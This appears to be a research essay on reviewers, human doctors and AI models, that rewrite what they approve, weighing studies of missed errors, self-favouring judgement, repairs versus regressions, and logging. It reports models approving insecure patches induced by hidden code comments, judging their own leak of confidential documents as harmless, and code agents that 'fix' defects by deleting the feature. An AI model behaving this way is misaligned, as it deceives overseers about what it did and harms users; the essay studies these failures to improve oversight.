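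Maintainability problems can slow later work on software. In two experiments that Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, fixing errors took 28% and 36% longer in the system with the poorer structure. But they point out that looking for such problems makes little sense if nobody will develop the software further. Nobody maintains a chatbot's reply after the patient reads it, so a reviewer who reviewed such replies the way people review code would mostly make edits of limited value.

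Reviewers also object to things that are fine. Mäntylä and Lassenius report that Siy and Votta found, across 130 inspection sessions, that 22% of findings were false positives, more than the 18% that were functional defects. The other 60% concerned maintainability. A reviewer who can rewrite the content could cause a regression by acting on any of those false positives.

AI assistance may skew what reviewers catch further towards minor problems. Kamalı and colleagues cite a finding that reviewers with AI help report more low-severity issues but no more high-severity defects. The overall catch rate would then rise even though m had not improved for the most serious faults. A safety reviewer's catch rate is therefore hard to interpret unless it counts dangerous faults separately from minor ones.

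### Doctors checking AI drafts

Doctors who answer patients from AI drafts are reviewers who can rewrite what they approve. Biro and colleagues tested how well this works in a simulation published in 2025, in which they asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four drafts contained significant errors. One misspelt a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

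*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, from PcMED Project, reports that 20 doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, which puts the miss rate m at roughly 0.67. At least 13 of the doctors missed each of the four errors. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis error, and one doctor caught all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the 20 doctors sent each faulty draft without changing a word, and at least 65% missed the error. So at least four doctors edited each faulty draft and still sent it with the error in place. An edit therefore doesn't show that the doctor found the error, and a clinic that judged its doctors' checking by the number of edits would have counted these as good reviews.

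Nineteen of the 20 doctors found the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most drafts were sound. They also mention workload, and a tendency to stop considering other diagnoses once the AI had offered a plausible one. The simulation was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

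The study also can't show whether being able to edit the drafts made the doctors worse at spotting errors. That would require a comparison group who could only approve or reject the same drafts, and the published summaries don't describe one. The sample was small, so if 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The patients were fictitious, whereas a family doctor may know a real patient well enough to notice that something is wrong.

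The gap between these doctors and Fagan's inspectors is large, even allowing for their different tasks. The inspectors worked in teams, used checklists of common errors and went through every piece of logic solely to find faults. The doctors each had 18 messages to deal with, and finding faults was only part of the work. This suggests that how people check matters a great deal, and that having a qualified person look at an output does little to guarantee that faults will be caught.

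Doctors in real clinics may be less willing than those in the simulation to send a draft unedited. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts, nearly all of those they used needed editing, and the time savings were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on a larger study, in which researchers analysed 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors and concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would writing the replies themselves. If careful checking takes longer than writing, a busy doctor has good reason to ignore the draft or to send it after only skimming it.

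## Does writing the fix distort the reviewer's judgement?

A reviewer who expects to repair a text may judge the original differently from one who can only pass or reject it. After rewriting part of the text, the reviewer may also judge the final version more leniently. Researchers have tested both effects on language models, but nearly always with a reviewer who had written either all of the text or none of it.

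### Expecting to repair

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) showed five models a description of what a short program should do, followed by a program, and asked whether the program met the description. The models could not run the code. The more than 700 tasks came from three standard collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had one correct program and one buggy one, so Jin and Chen could count false rejections and false acceptances separately.

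They used three prompts. One asked only for a yes or a no, another also asked for a short explanation, and the longest asked for a verdict, an explanation and, if the verdict was no, a corrected program. The verdict always came first. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so only the expectation of having to write a correction, not the correction itself, could have influenced the verdict.

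Asking for an explanation can also change a verdict, so the effect of the repair step is the difference between the results of the second and third prompts. The table shows the share of correct HumanEval programs that each model rejected. The last column comes from a later experiment in which Jin and Chen reran the longest prompt.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Explanation and fix, second run |
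|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 70.7% |
| Mistral Small | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 82.3% |

GPT-4o rejected 43 of the 164 correct programs when it gave only a verdict, 96 when it also had to explain, and 120 when it had to offer a fix. Asking for a fix did not help GPT-4o catch more buggy programs on HumanEval, because it had accepted four when it gave only a verdict and none when it also had to explain. For Mistral, adding the repair step reduced false acceptances from 14.6% to 4.9%.

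Claude's false rejections rose by ten points between two runs of the same prompt, and Gemini's fell by nine, so differences of a few points could easily arise by chance and mean little. GPT-4o and Mistral became clearly stricter at the repair step in all three collections and in both runs, by 12 to 15 points for GPT-4o and 18 to 30 for Mistral. Claude became stricter by 2 to 12 points. Gemini's increase disappeared in the second run. Llama rejected slightly fewer correct programs when it had to fix them, though it was already rejecting most of them.

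The prospect of repair may not have caused the change. With the second prompt, the models had to explain why the code did or did not meet the description, but with the third they had to explain only if they answered no. Detailed instructions about what to do with a fault may also suggest that there is one. Jin and Chen acknowledge that their wording could imply different standards, and they tried only one wording of each prompt. The models are also dated. Four of the five came out in early 2025 or before, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet is more than a year old.

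The explanations suggest that the models were not simply reading more carefully. Jin and Chen classified 4,190 explanations for false rejections. In almost half, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an example that would make it fail, and in another 14% it relied on a requirement that the description did not contain. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 cases, and in 93% of these it rejected a program while describing the code as correct.

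The catch rate mostly held steady or improved in these results, which is evidence against the worry that rewriting reviewers will read the original less strictly because they can fix it later. However, false rejections increased, and these lead a rewriting reviewer to change sound text.

A proposed fix can also help expose a false rejection. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs the original program and the model's corrected version on the same tests. If the original passes and the "correction" either behaves identically or fails, the filter changes the rejection to an acceptance. This cut GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval from 70.7% to 23.2%, while false acceptances rose from zero to 1.8%. The method needs good tests, which don't exist for a reply to a patient, but a second reader could compare the two versions and ask what the change was meant to correct.

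Being able to make changes may have the opposite effect on people. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm they knew was imperfect. More people chose the algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, and how much they could adjust them made little difference. Their forecasts improved as a result, because the algorithm was more accurate than they were.

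The same reassurance could do harm when the draft is faulty. A doctor who knows they can reword an AI's reply may feel in control of it and check the advice less carefully. This might partly explain why some doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation edited faulty drafts without removing the errors, though making forecasts is very different from checking medical advice.

### Judging one's own words

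Daneman and Stainton (1993), in *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, found that people missed more errors when proofreading their own essays than when proofreading other people's, and attributed this to the writers' familiarity with the text. So a reviewer who rereads their own correction may overlook even a slip such as "every sixty hours", as well as any misunderstanding behind the edit.

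The best evidence on language models comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), which had ten models rate the same work in different settings. In the neutral setting, the work appeared in a new conversation as part of the user's message. In the others, it appeared as the model's own output, either earlier in the same answer or in its previous turn. The paper defines self-attribution bias as rating the work more favourably in these settings than in the neutral one.

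In one experiment, models wrote patches (small code changes) for real software problems and rated each patch from 0 to 10 for correctness. The software's own tests showed which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

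| Where the model rated its own patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 | about 1% |
| In its next turn | 0.92 | about 8% |
| In the same answer that contained the patch | 0.89 | about 11% |

Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, which made the scores less informative. A developer therefore can't fully correct the problem by requiring a higher score for approval.

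In another test, Khullar and colleagues hid comments in a project's code that encouraged models to write insecure patches, then asked the models whether to approve those patches. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when it was presented as their own work. The test included only cases where the hidden comments had worked, so this ratio doesn't apply to ordinary code.

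In a simulated office where it could send emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak was presented as the model's own action. The opposite pattern was five to ten times rarer.

Khullar and colleagues tested whether the bias comes from authorship or from the format of the conversation. They placed one model's code in another model's turn, as if the second model had written it. Most of the bias disappeared in the coding tests, so it seems to depend on the model having actually written the code. But in computer-use scenarios that the researchers had prepared themselves, the bias appeared even though the models had not produced the actions.

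In the correctness test, a model that rated another model's patches scored 0.99 even when the patches were presented as its own. A company that tests its rewriting reviewer on stock examples before using it could get a similarly high score, then find that the reviewer does worse on text it has just written.

Simply telling a model that it wrote a patch had little effect. Ratings were typically within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale, whatever the model was told about authorship. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They had ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rate sets of 20 story ingredients that models had picked from a fixed list of 200, so there was no writing style to recognise. The same set scored about 0.42 points higher on a scale of 1 to 7 when labelled "your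 own selection" than when labelled "another language model". The actual source of the selection made no difference.

The two results may be closer than they look. A shift of 0.42 is 7% of the range that Chae and colleagues used, and half a point is 5% of the range in the coding study. Tastes in stories are also easier to sway than judgements about whether code is safe. In either case, leaving the author's name out of the approval prompt has no downside.

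More reasoning before a verdict doesn't reliably reduce the bias. Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the security of code and found no consistent effect on the bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, reported that long reasoning made models less likely to favour their own wrong answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this with tighter controls and found only limited evidence for it.

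### How much of it is really favouritism?

These two studies are part of a larger body of research on self-preference, a model's tendency to choose its own answer over someone else's. Much of the early evidence for it was weak. A strong model often prefers its own answers because they are better, as Chen and colleagues found on tasks with a known solution.

Roytburg and colleagues point out that a model may choose its own wrong answer out of confusion rather than favouritism, because a model that gets a question wrong will probably also struggle to judge answers to it. To separate the two, they replaced the model's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the model to judge again. In a reading test, Llama 4 Scout preferred its own wrong answer to a correct one 35.3% of the time, but this was only 6.5 percentage points more often than it preferred other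 models' wrong answers. When they repeated four earlier studies, confusion explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant.

This criticism weakens the evidence for self-attribution bias much less, because the same model rated the same patch twice and the difficulty of the problem could not explain the difference between the ratings. In other studies, the favouritism that remains after accounting for this criticism is smaller than the early work suggested, but Gemma 2 9B still preferred its own inferior answers by 22.9 points in a test of general helpfulness.

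Models also correct fewer errors when the errors appear in their own turn. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same mistake, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Tsui then calculated a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's answer ÷ success rate with the error in the user's message)

On average, 14 open models were less likely to reach the right result when a mistake was in their own answer than when the user had made it. The average relative drop, called the blind spot, was 64.5%. A model whose success rate fell from 80% to 20% would have a blind spot of 75%. These models had not learned to reason at length before answering, and their training data contained very few examples of a writer stopping to correct an error. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot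 by 89.3%.

That last result suggests that much of the failure comes from carrying on with an answer rather than from defending it. Nobody had asked the models to check anything when the error was in their own turn, whereas a reviewer at the approval stage is explicitly told to check. Tsui also claims only that the text's position in the conversation has an effect, because the models had not made the planted mistakes themselves. When Tsui took mistakes that models had really made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The models may have been unable to recognise most of the rest in any setting.

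The simplest precaution is to start a new conversation for the approval. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 items (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The reviewer found 27.1% of the errors in a new session and 28.3% in the session that had produced the work. It raised fewer false alarms in the new session, but the overall difference was not significant. An earlier version of the paper claimed a clear advantage for the new session. Song withdrew that claim after finding that the records of one run could not be verified, and the advantage disappeared without that run.

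In Song's test, a second review in the original session had a combined score of 21.7% for errors found and false alarms avoided, against 28.6% for a review in a new session. But even the single-review result doesn't contradict the coding study. Song planted the errors after the model had written the text, so the model was never judging its own mistakes, as a reviewer that has just made a bad edit would be. Self-attribution bias mostly faded when models rated code they had not written.

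### A reviewer who changes one sentence

A reviewer who changes "every four hours" to "every six hours" has written a few words of the reply and read the rest as an outsider. No published experiment seems to have tested how such a small edit affects the reviewer's judgement, for instance by letting some reviewers edit one sentence of another writer's draft and comparing how strictly they and other reviewers judge the result. The coding study gives some reason to expect that a reviewer would still judge the untouched text fairly and go easier on the few words it wrote. But the reviewer gives one verdict on the whole reply, and satisfaction with the correction could affect that verdict too.

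Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, come closest to testing mixed authorship. Their models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts, gave reasons, and then judged their own answers against other models'. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to prefer that answer when it was wrong. For example, Mistral Small chose the correct rival answer 33.5% of the time, up from 26.8%. Small changes in wording can therefore affect how a model judges a text, at least when they make its own writing less familiar.

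Mahbub and Feng then tried the reverse, which looks more like a reviewer's rewrite. Each judge paraphrased the rival's answer, so both answers were now in the judge's style. They expected this to make the judgement fairer, but the judges favoured their own wrong answers even more. With no difference in style left, the judges seemed to choose the answer they agreed with, even though they had reworded the other one themselves.

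In a third test, Mahbub and Feng attached the judge's own reasoning to the rival's correct choice. The three stronger models became more likely to pick that choice, even though it went against their original answer. So both wording and agreement affect the judge's choice. A reviewer's correction will usually match the reviewer in both, because the reviewer writes what it believes in its own style. That makes the correction a likely place for a misunderstanding to survive, even in an otherwise well-checked text.

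Models also tend to prefer their own versions of other people's writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had models produce their own versions of 2,245 human-written résumés and then act as recruiters. After controlling for quality, the researchers measured self-preference over the human versions at 67% to 82%. Results were mixed when the models compared their versions with those from other models. A reviewer with a similar bias would probably choose its own rewrite over a person's original, even if the original was just as good.

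A second model might well make the same choice. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. But the models favoured their own text over other models' text by only 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), which could be chance. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and so has an interest in the question, though the data are public. If the finding holds for newer models, having a different model approve the text would protect against one reviewer's misunderstanding, but not against a general preference for text that sounds like AI.

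An older experiment, Xu, Zhu and colleagues' *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), tested almost the same arrangement of a reviewer rewriting what it approves, except that the model also wrote the first draft. Models translated a text, criticised their translation, rewrote it, and kept the rewrite only if they gave it a higher score. GPT-4 overrated its first translations from Yoruba into English by an average of 8.06 points on a 25-point scale, compared with a human rater. After ten rounds the gap was 14.6 points, and the human rater found no measurable improvement in the translations.

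In one example, the original sentence said that some four-month-old mice used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4 wrote that "four rats without diabetes" had developed it. Two rewrites changed the description of the rats to "non-diabetic" and "he added" to "he elaborated", but the meaning was still backwards. GPT-4 raised its own score from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human gave −11 both times.

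Some of that inflation would occur even if the model were not biased toward its own work. Its scores contain random errors, so if it keeps only the rewrites that score higher, it will tend to keep the ones it overrated. The same can happen in any system that rewrites a text until an evaluator passes it, including RAIL Guard's loop, where a separate model does the rewriting. Each extra attempt gives the evaluator another chance to make a mistake in the text's favour. A fresh evaluator that scores only the final version would avoid this selection effect.

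Another option is for the reviewer to propose a fix and the producer to decide whether to accept it. This would fail if producers rejected valid fixes because they favoured their own drafts. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using 85 drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as to write in capital letters. For each draft, they offered one correction that a program had confirmed was valid. Models that had written the drafts rejected 15.3% of the corrections, compared with 20.4% for models that had not, a difference of −5.1 points (95% interval −12.9 to 2.7).

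The producers showed no sign of defending their drafts, although the comparison is rough because some of the outside models were much stricter than others. The models were also mid-range, and the corrections left little room for disagreement. More importantly, every correction was good, so the experiment shows that these producers usually accept a valid fix, but not whether they would notice if the reviewer got the dose wrong or dropped a warning.

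## Do rewrites repair more than they break?

A reviewer's rewrite can improve an output. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote 256 replies by AI agents, using the record of each agent's work. The share of unusable replies fell from 52% to 36%. For Claude Opus 5 it fell from 72% to 47%, and for GPT-5.6 Sol from 25% to 13%. Five people also rated the originals and rewrites of 83 of the replies. Each person saw only one version of a reply, without knowing which, and their ratings confirmed the improvement.

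The rewrites were also more accurate, with 1.13 errors and omissions per reply, down from 1.41. The conditions favoured rewriting, because the rewriter had the facts it needed to explain what the agent had left unclear. For example, where Claude Opus 5 had mentioned "read_file", the rewrite said "the file-viewing tool". A reviewer has a similar advantage when correcting a dose with the medicine's leaflet open.

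These are net figures, so the rewriter may also have spoiled some good replies. We need to count repairs and regressions separately to find out whether rewriting is worth it in general.

### Two models, four pairings

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, using 116 medium and hard programming contest problems from the LiveCodeBench collection. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote a program for every problem, then reviewed their own programs and each other's. The reviewer could not run the code. It always wrote out a final program, either the original draft or a corrected version, and hidden tests then checked whether it worked.

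| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Fixed | Broken | Passed after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |

Both gains and the loss were statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. So GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts but made Claude's worse.

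Claude's rewrites of GPT-5.5's drafts had the largest effect, but Claude passed 106 problems when it wrote the programs itself, two more than this pairing did. Using Claude alone also cost about half as much, at $0.23 per problem instead of $0.44. Some of the benefit of review may therefore come from a stronger model solving the problem again. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 also fixed 21 of its own 33 failing programs. At least one of Claude's 26 fixes only removed formatting marks that stopped the test software from reading the program, which a simple script could have done.

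### The break-even point

Let p be the share of originals that are sound, F the chance that the reviewer fixes a faulty original, and B the chance that it breaks a sound one. Faulty originals make up 1 − p of the total, so:

change in the share of sound outputs = (1 − p) × F − p × B

Rewriting helps when (1 − p) × F is greater than p × B, or equivalently when p is below F ÷ (F + B).

Claude reviewed 116 programs drafted by GPT-5.5, of which 83 were already sound (p = 0.716). It fixed 26 of the 33 faulty drafts (F = 0.79) and broke 5 of the 83 sound ones (B = 0.06). The fixes raised the share of programs that passed by 0.284 × 0.79 = 0.224, and the breakages lowered it by 0.716 × 0.06 = 0.043. The net gain was 0.181, or 21 more passing programs.

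| Writer and reviewer | Sound originals (p) | F | B | Rewriting helps if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reviewed by Claude | 72% | 79% | 6% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5, reviewed by itself | 72% | 64% | 7% | 90% |
| Claude, reviewed by itself | 91% | 30% | 3% | 91% |
| Claude, reviewed by GPT-5.5 | 91% | 30% | 12% | 71% |

A reviewer can therefore become harmful when the producer improves, even if the reviewer gets no worse. If GPT-5.5 had fixed and broken Claude's drafts at the same rates as its own, it would have fixed about six of the ten faulty drafts and broken about eight of the 106 sound ones, a net loss of one or two programs instead of a gain of 15.

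The actual loss was ten programs, so most of it came from worse rates. F may well fall as producers improve, because the faults that remain are harder to find and fix. B may rise when a reviewer doesn't understand a stronger writer's approach. Xiang and colleagues note that their experiment can't separate the effect of the direction of review from the effect of the difference in ability between the two models. They cite Olausson and colleagues, who found the largest gains when a stronger model repaired a weaker one's code.

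The break-even figures are rough because Claude left only ten faulty programs. A reviewer that fixes three out of ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The experiment also covers only two models, and both companies have since released newer ones.

The formula also gives every fault the same weight, which is rarely right for safety. If releasing a faulty answer is ten times as bad as spoiling a sound one, we should multiply F by ten. The break-even point for GPT-5.5 reviewing Claude then rises from 71% to 96%, and rewriting would be worthwhile. But this weighting assumes that spoiled answers are only mildly bad, and a reviewer that drops the alcohol warning from a sound reply has made that reply dangerous.

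### Small repairs and fresh starts

Xiang and colleagues read some of the fixes and regressions and concluded that helpful reviewers make small repairs, while harmful ones discard a working draft and start again. In one successful fix, GPT-5.5 restored some missing values in its own program and changed nothing else. In one regression, it replaced Claude's working method for calculating medians with one that failed.

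They describe this as an interpretation, since they did not measure how often each reviewer rewrote a whole program. Two of their examples don't fit it. GPT-5.5 fixed one of Claude's failing programs by replacing its entire approach, and it broke one of its own programs by deleting a single safeguard.

Xiang and colleagues published their drafts and final programs, so anyone could measure the size of each edit and check whether heavily edited programs fail more often. If they do, it might only be because reviewers rewrite more when the problem is hard.

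### Deciding whether to intervene

The reviewers in this experiment were allowed to return the original text, but they didn't have to decide first whether it needed changing. Xiang and colleagues think this may have led GPT-5.5 to rewrite too readily, and they suggest asking reviewers to decide before they rewrite anything.

With a separate decision, only rejected originals reach the rewriting stage:

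F = catch rate × chance that the repair works

B = false rejection rate × chance that the "repair" does damage

The decision helps only if the reviewer rejects faulty originals more often than sound ones. If it rejects both at the same rate, F and B shrink by the same proportion and the break-even point doesn't change.

Suppose a preliminary check had sent 70% of Claude's faulty programs and 10% of the sound ones to GPT-5.5, which then fixed and broke programs at the same rates as before. It would have fixed about two and broken about one, a small net gain instead of a net loss of ten. This estimate is probably optimistic if GPT-5.5 does the check itself, because it is likely to misunderstand the sound programs it wrongly rejects, and so break them. Jin and Chen found that asking for a repair in the same prompt as the check can also raise some models' false rejection rates.

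*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter that decides whether a response needs rewriting. A classifier first checks for six kinds of harm, such as social bias and violence. If it finds one, it passes the response to a component trained to correct that kind of harm. If it finds none, the system can return the original unchanged. The classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was above 80%. That is useful but far from perfect, and any false alarm still sends a harmless response for correction.

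Agents that review and repair code seem bad at leaving sound work alone. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, asked three Claude models to review pull requests, fix any problems and commit the result. Five of the 30 pull requests had nothing wrong with them, and each model reviewed those five pull requests five times each. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, edited the code in 16 of its 25 runs. The medium one, Sonnet 5.5, edited it in all 25. The largest, Fable 5.1, edited it in 20 and deleted the new feature in the other five.

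An unnecessary edit may be harmless, but deleting a feature is a clear regression. Fable also repaired 45% of the runs that contained planted defects. If it repairs defective pull requests at that rate and breaks at least 20% of sound ones, it would do more harm than good once more than about 69% of pull requests arrived sound. The study included only five sound pull requests, so this figure is an illustration rather than an estimate.

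Wynter gave the agents the findings of an external checker. The checker reported nothing on the five sound pull requests, and the agents left that code unchanged in all 75 runs. But these agents had been told to fix the reported findings, not to look for problems, so the instructions may partly explain the difference. When Haiku and Sonnet worked from GitHub Copilot's review comments instead, each edited sound code in 12 of 15 runs.

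False findings can also make a repair fail. *CIVER* (Song, Haque et al., 2027) gave a coding agent 121 software issues to resolve. The agent resolved 61% with no review, 53% with false review findings and 93% with accurate ones. False findings lost it about ten issues, far fewer than the 39 it gained from accurate ones. But a reviewer can only make an accurate finding where there is a fault, so false findings matter more as producers improve.

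All these comparisons are between rewriting an output and releasing it unchanged. A reviewer that only gives verdicts can instead hold a faulty output back. If it catches faults at the same rate as a rewriting reviewer, it releases only the faults it misses, while the rewriting reviewer also releases failed repairs and regressions. Claude left seven of GPT-5.5's faulty programs unfixed and broke five that had worked, so 12 programs failed after its review. Holding an output back makes the user wait for another draft, which may also be faulty, so rewriting makes most sense when a late answer is nearly as bad as a wrong one.

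### Removing the fault by removing the feature

Deletion was even more common in the other 25 pull requests, where Wynter had planted 31 defects. Most of the defects violated a project's own rules, such as a ban on one part of a program using another. Each model again attempted each pull request five times, for 125 runs per model. The table shows the models' results without the external checker.

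| Model | Defect gone | Defect repaired, code compiles and feature kept | Runs that removed the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 26% | 13 of 125 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 72% | 46% | 31 of 125 |
| Fable 5.1 | 80% | 45% | 44 of 125 |

Fable often removed the defect by deleting the new file that contained it. This satisfies an instruction to fix any problems the pull request introduces, but the developer loses the feature they wanted to add. A test that checks only whether the defect is gone would count every deletion as a success and rank Fable above Sonnet, although the two repaired almost the same share of runs.

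The same thing could happen in a reply to a patient. If the reviewer deletes the sentence with the wrong dosing interval, a checker looking for that error will pass the reply, but the patient won't know how often to take the painkiller.

The external checker, a commercial product called CodeAssure, also warned agents when they had removed a file that the pull request added. With this warning on, Fable removed no features, Sonnet removed two and Haiku removed seven. With it off, but the checker's other findings still available, Fable removed 17, Sonnet 29 and Haiku 19.

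The warning covered only missing files, and some agents deleted things in other ways. Across all the workflows Wynter tested, 21 supposed repairs in Python kept the file but removed the behaviour the pull request had added. A safety reviewer that checks whether a rewritten reply still has all its paragraphs could similarly miss a warning deleted from within one.

Wynter is affiliated with CodeAssure Labs, which makes the checker, so the product's results call for some caution. Repair rates rose to between 69% and 93% when agents had the checker's findings, but the company had configured it with each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke. Wynter wrote the scoring rules before the runs, and the scoring program did not use the checker. The results on deletions by agents working alone depend less on the product's quality, although they also help make the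 case for buying it.

### People's repairs also fail

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) studied bug fixes in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, the figure was 39%.

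Yin and colleagues suggest that the developers and reviewers behind incorrect fixes usually didn't know the code well enough. For example, 27% of these fixes came from developers who had never touched the files involved. Without knowing what share of all fixes such developers made, we can't tell whether they were more error-prone. The worry is still plausible for a rewriting reviewer, who often knows less about the work than its producer does.

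These percentages are more relevant to F, since they suggest that even a reviewer who correctly spots a fault will often fail to repair it properly. They are not values of B, because every original already contained a bug. Operating systems are unusually complicated, so the failure rate should be lower for a simple correction such as changing "four" to "six".

*Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?* (Gu, Barr and colleagues, 2010) found that bad fixes accounted for up to 9% of all bugs in three Java projects. This is a share of bugs rather than of fixes, so it doesn't conflict with the higher figures for operating systems. Both studies count a fix as bad if it leaves the bug in place or creates a new one.

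### Rewriting unsafe text

Researchers who test the rewriting of unsafe text usually have a language model judge the rewrites, and the results depend heavily on what it checks. In *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one assessor flags unsafe answers, selects the examples that train the rewriter, and decides whether each rewrite is safe enough to release. It accepted 99.1% of answers after one rewrite. We should expect a high figure, because the rewriter had learned from examples that the same assessor approved.

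Bei and colleagues therefore also had two outside models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2, score the rewrites from 1 to 4 on safety, how much legitimate information they kept, and how well they served the legitimate part of the request. A rewrite counted as good if it scored at least 3 on every measure that applied, and 76.8% did.

The 99.1% and 76.8% figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean that the assessor passed many unsafe answers. The outside judges gave an average safety score of 3.98 out of 4. A rewrite that failed on safety would have scored 2 or less, so only about 1% can have failed. Nearly all the other rejected rewrites must have lost legitimate content or become unhelpful. Answers from the safety-tuned rewriter in RAIL Guard similarly passed the evaluator but became less useful.

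The loss of content could be larger than these scores suggest. The judges gave full marks for keeping information when the original had no legitimate content to lose, which raises the average. Both judges were also language models, which may favor model-written text.

Rewriting an answer afterwards may also work less well than steering the model as it writes. In *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), GPT-4o had to keep safe answers to questions about images and rewrite unsafe ones, which made the answers safer. But the paper's own method, which steers the model during generation, produced more accurate safety judgments and, on a test of excessive caution, fewer refusals. This comparison comes from the paper that proposes the competing method, and a current model might rewrite better than GPT-4o, which is now old.

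*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes LLaDA-Guard, a system that rewrites the user's request instead of the answer. LLaDA-Guard finds the words that contribute most to its classifying a request as unsafe, blanks them out and fills the gaps with safer words. A separate model, Qwen3Guard, checks the result, and the process repeats until Qwen3Guard accepts the request or LLaDA-Guard reaches its limit on changes.

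On average, the system turned 60.7% of unsafe requests into ones that Qwen3Guard accepted, but the rates on the individual test sets were 99%, 55% and 17%. Because Qwen3Guard is a separate judge, the system doesn't approve its own rewrites, but repeated attempts can still inflate the pass rate, as in RAIL Guard's loop.

A rewritten request can also be accepted even though it has lost the user's meaning. One request for the best ways to cause the end of the world became a request for the best ways to "understand the concept of the universe". The new request is safe, but an answer to it wouldn't help a novelist writing about an apocalypse. Lek and colleagues did not measure how often rewritten requests kept their meaning, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

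## Does a rewrite erase the original failure from the record?

When a reviewer rewrites a bad draft, the user never sees the failure. Whether it disappears from the record depends on what the system stores. RAIL Guard, for example, keeps the earlier versions of an answer. If a doctor corrects an AI draft in an ordinary message window, the only record may be the message the doctor sent.

### One draft, three logs

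Take the painkiller reply again, in which the reviewer corrects the unsafe "every four hours", drops the warning about alcohol and approves the result.

A final-only log stores the reply the patient received. A flagged log stores the same reply with a mark showing the reviewer edited it. A full log stores the draft, every change, the reason for each change and the name of the person who made it.

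Suppose the patient drinks while taking the drug and falls ill, and the clinic investigates a month later.

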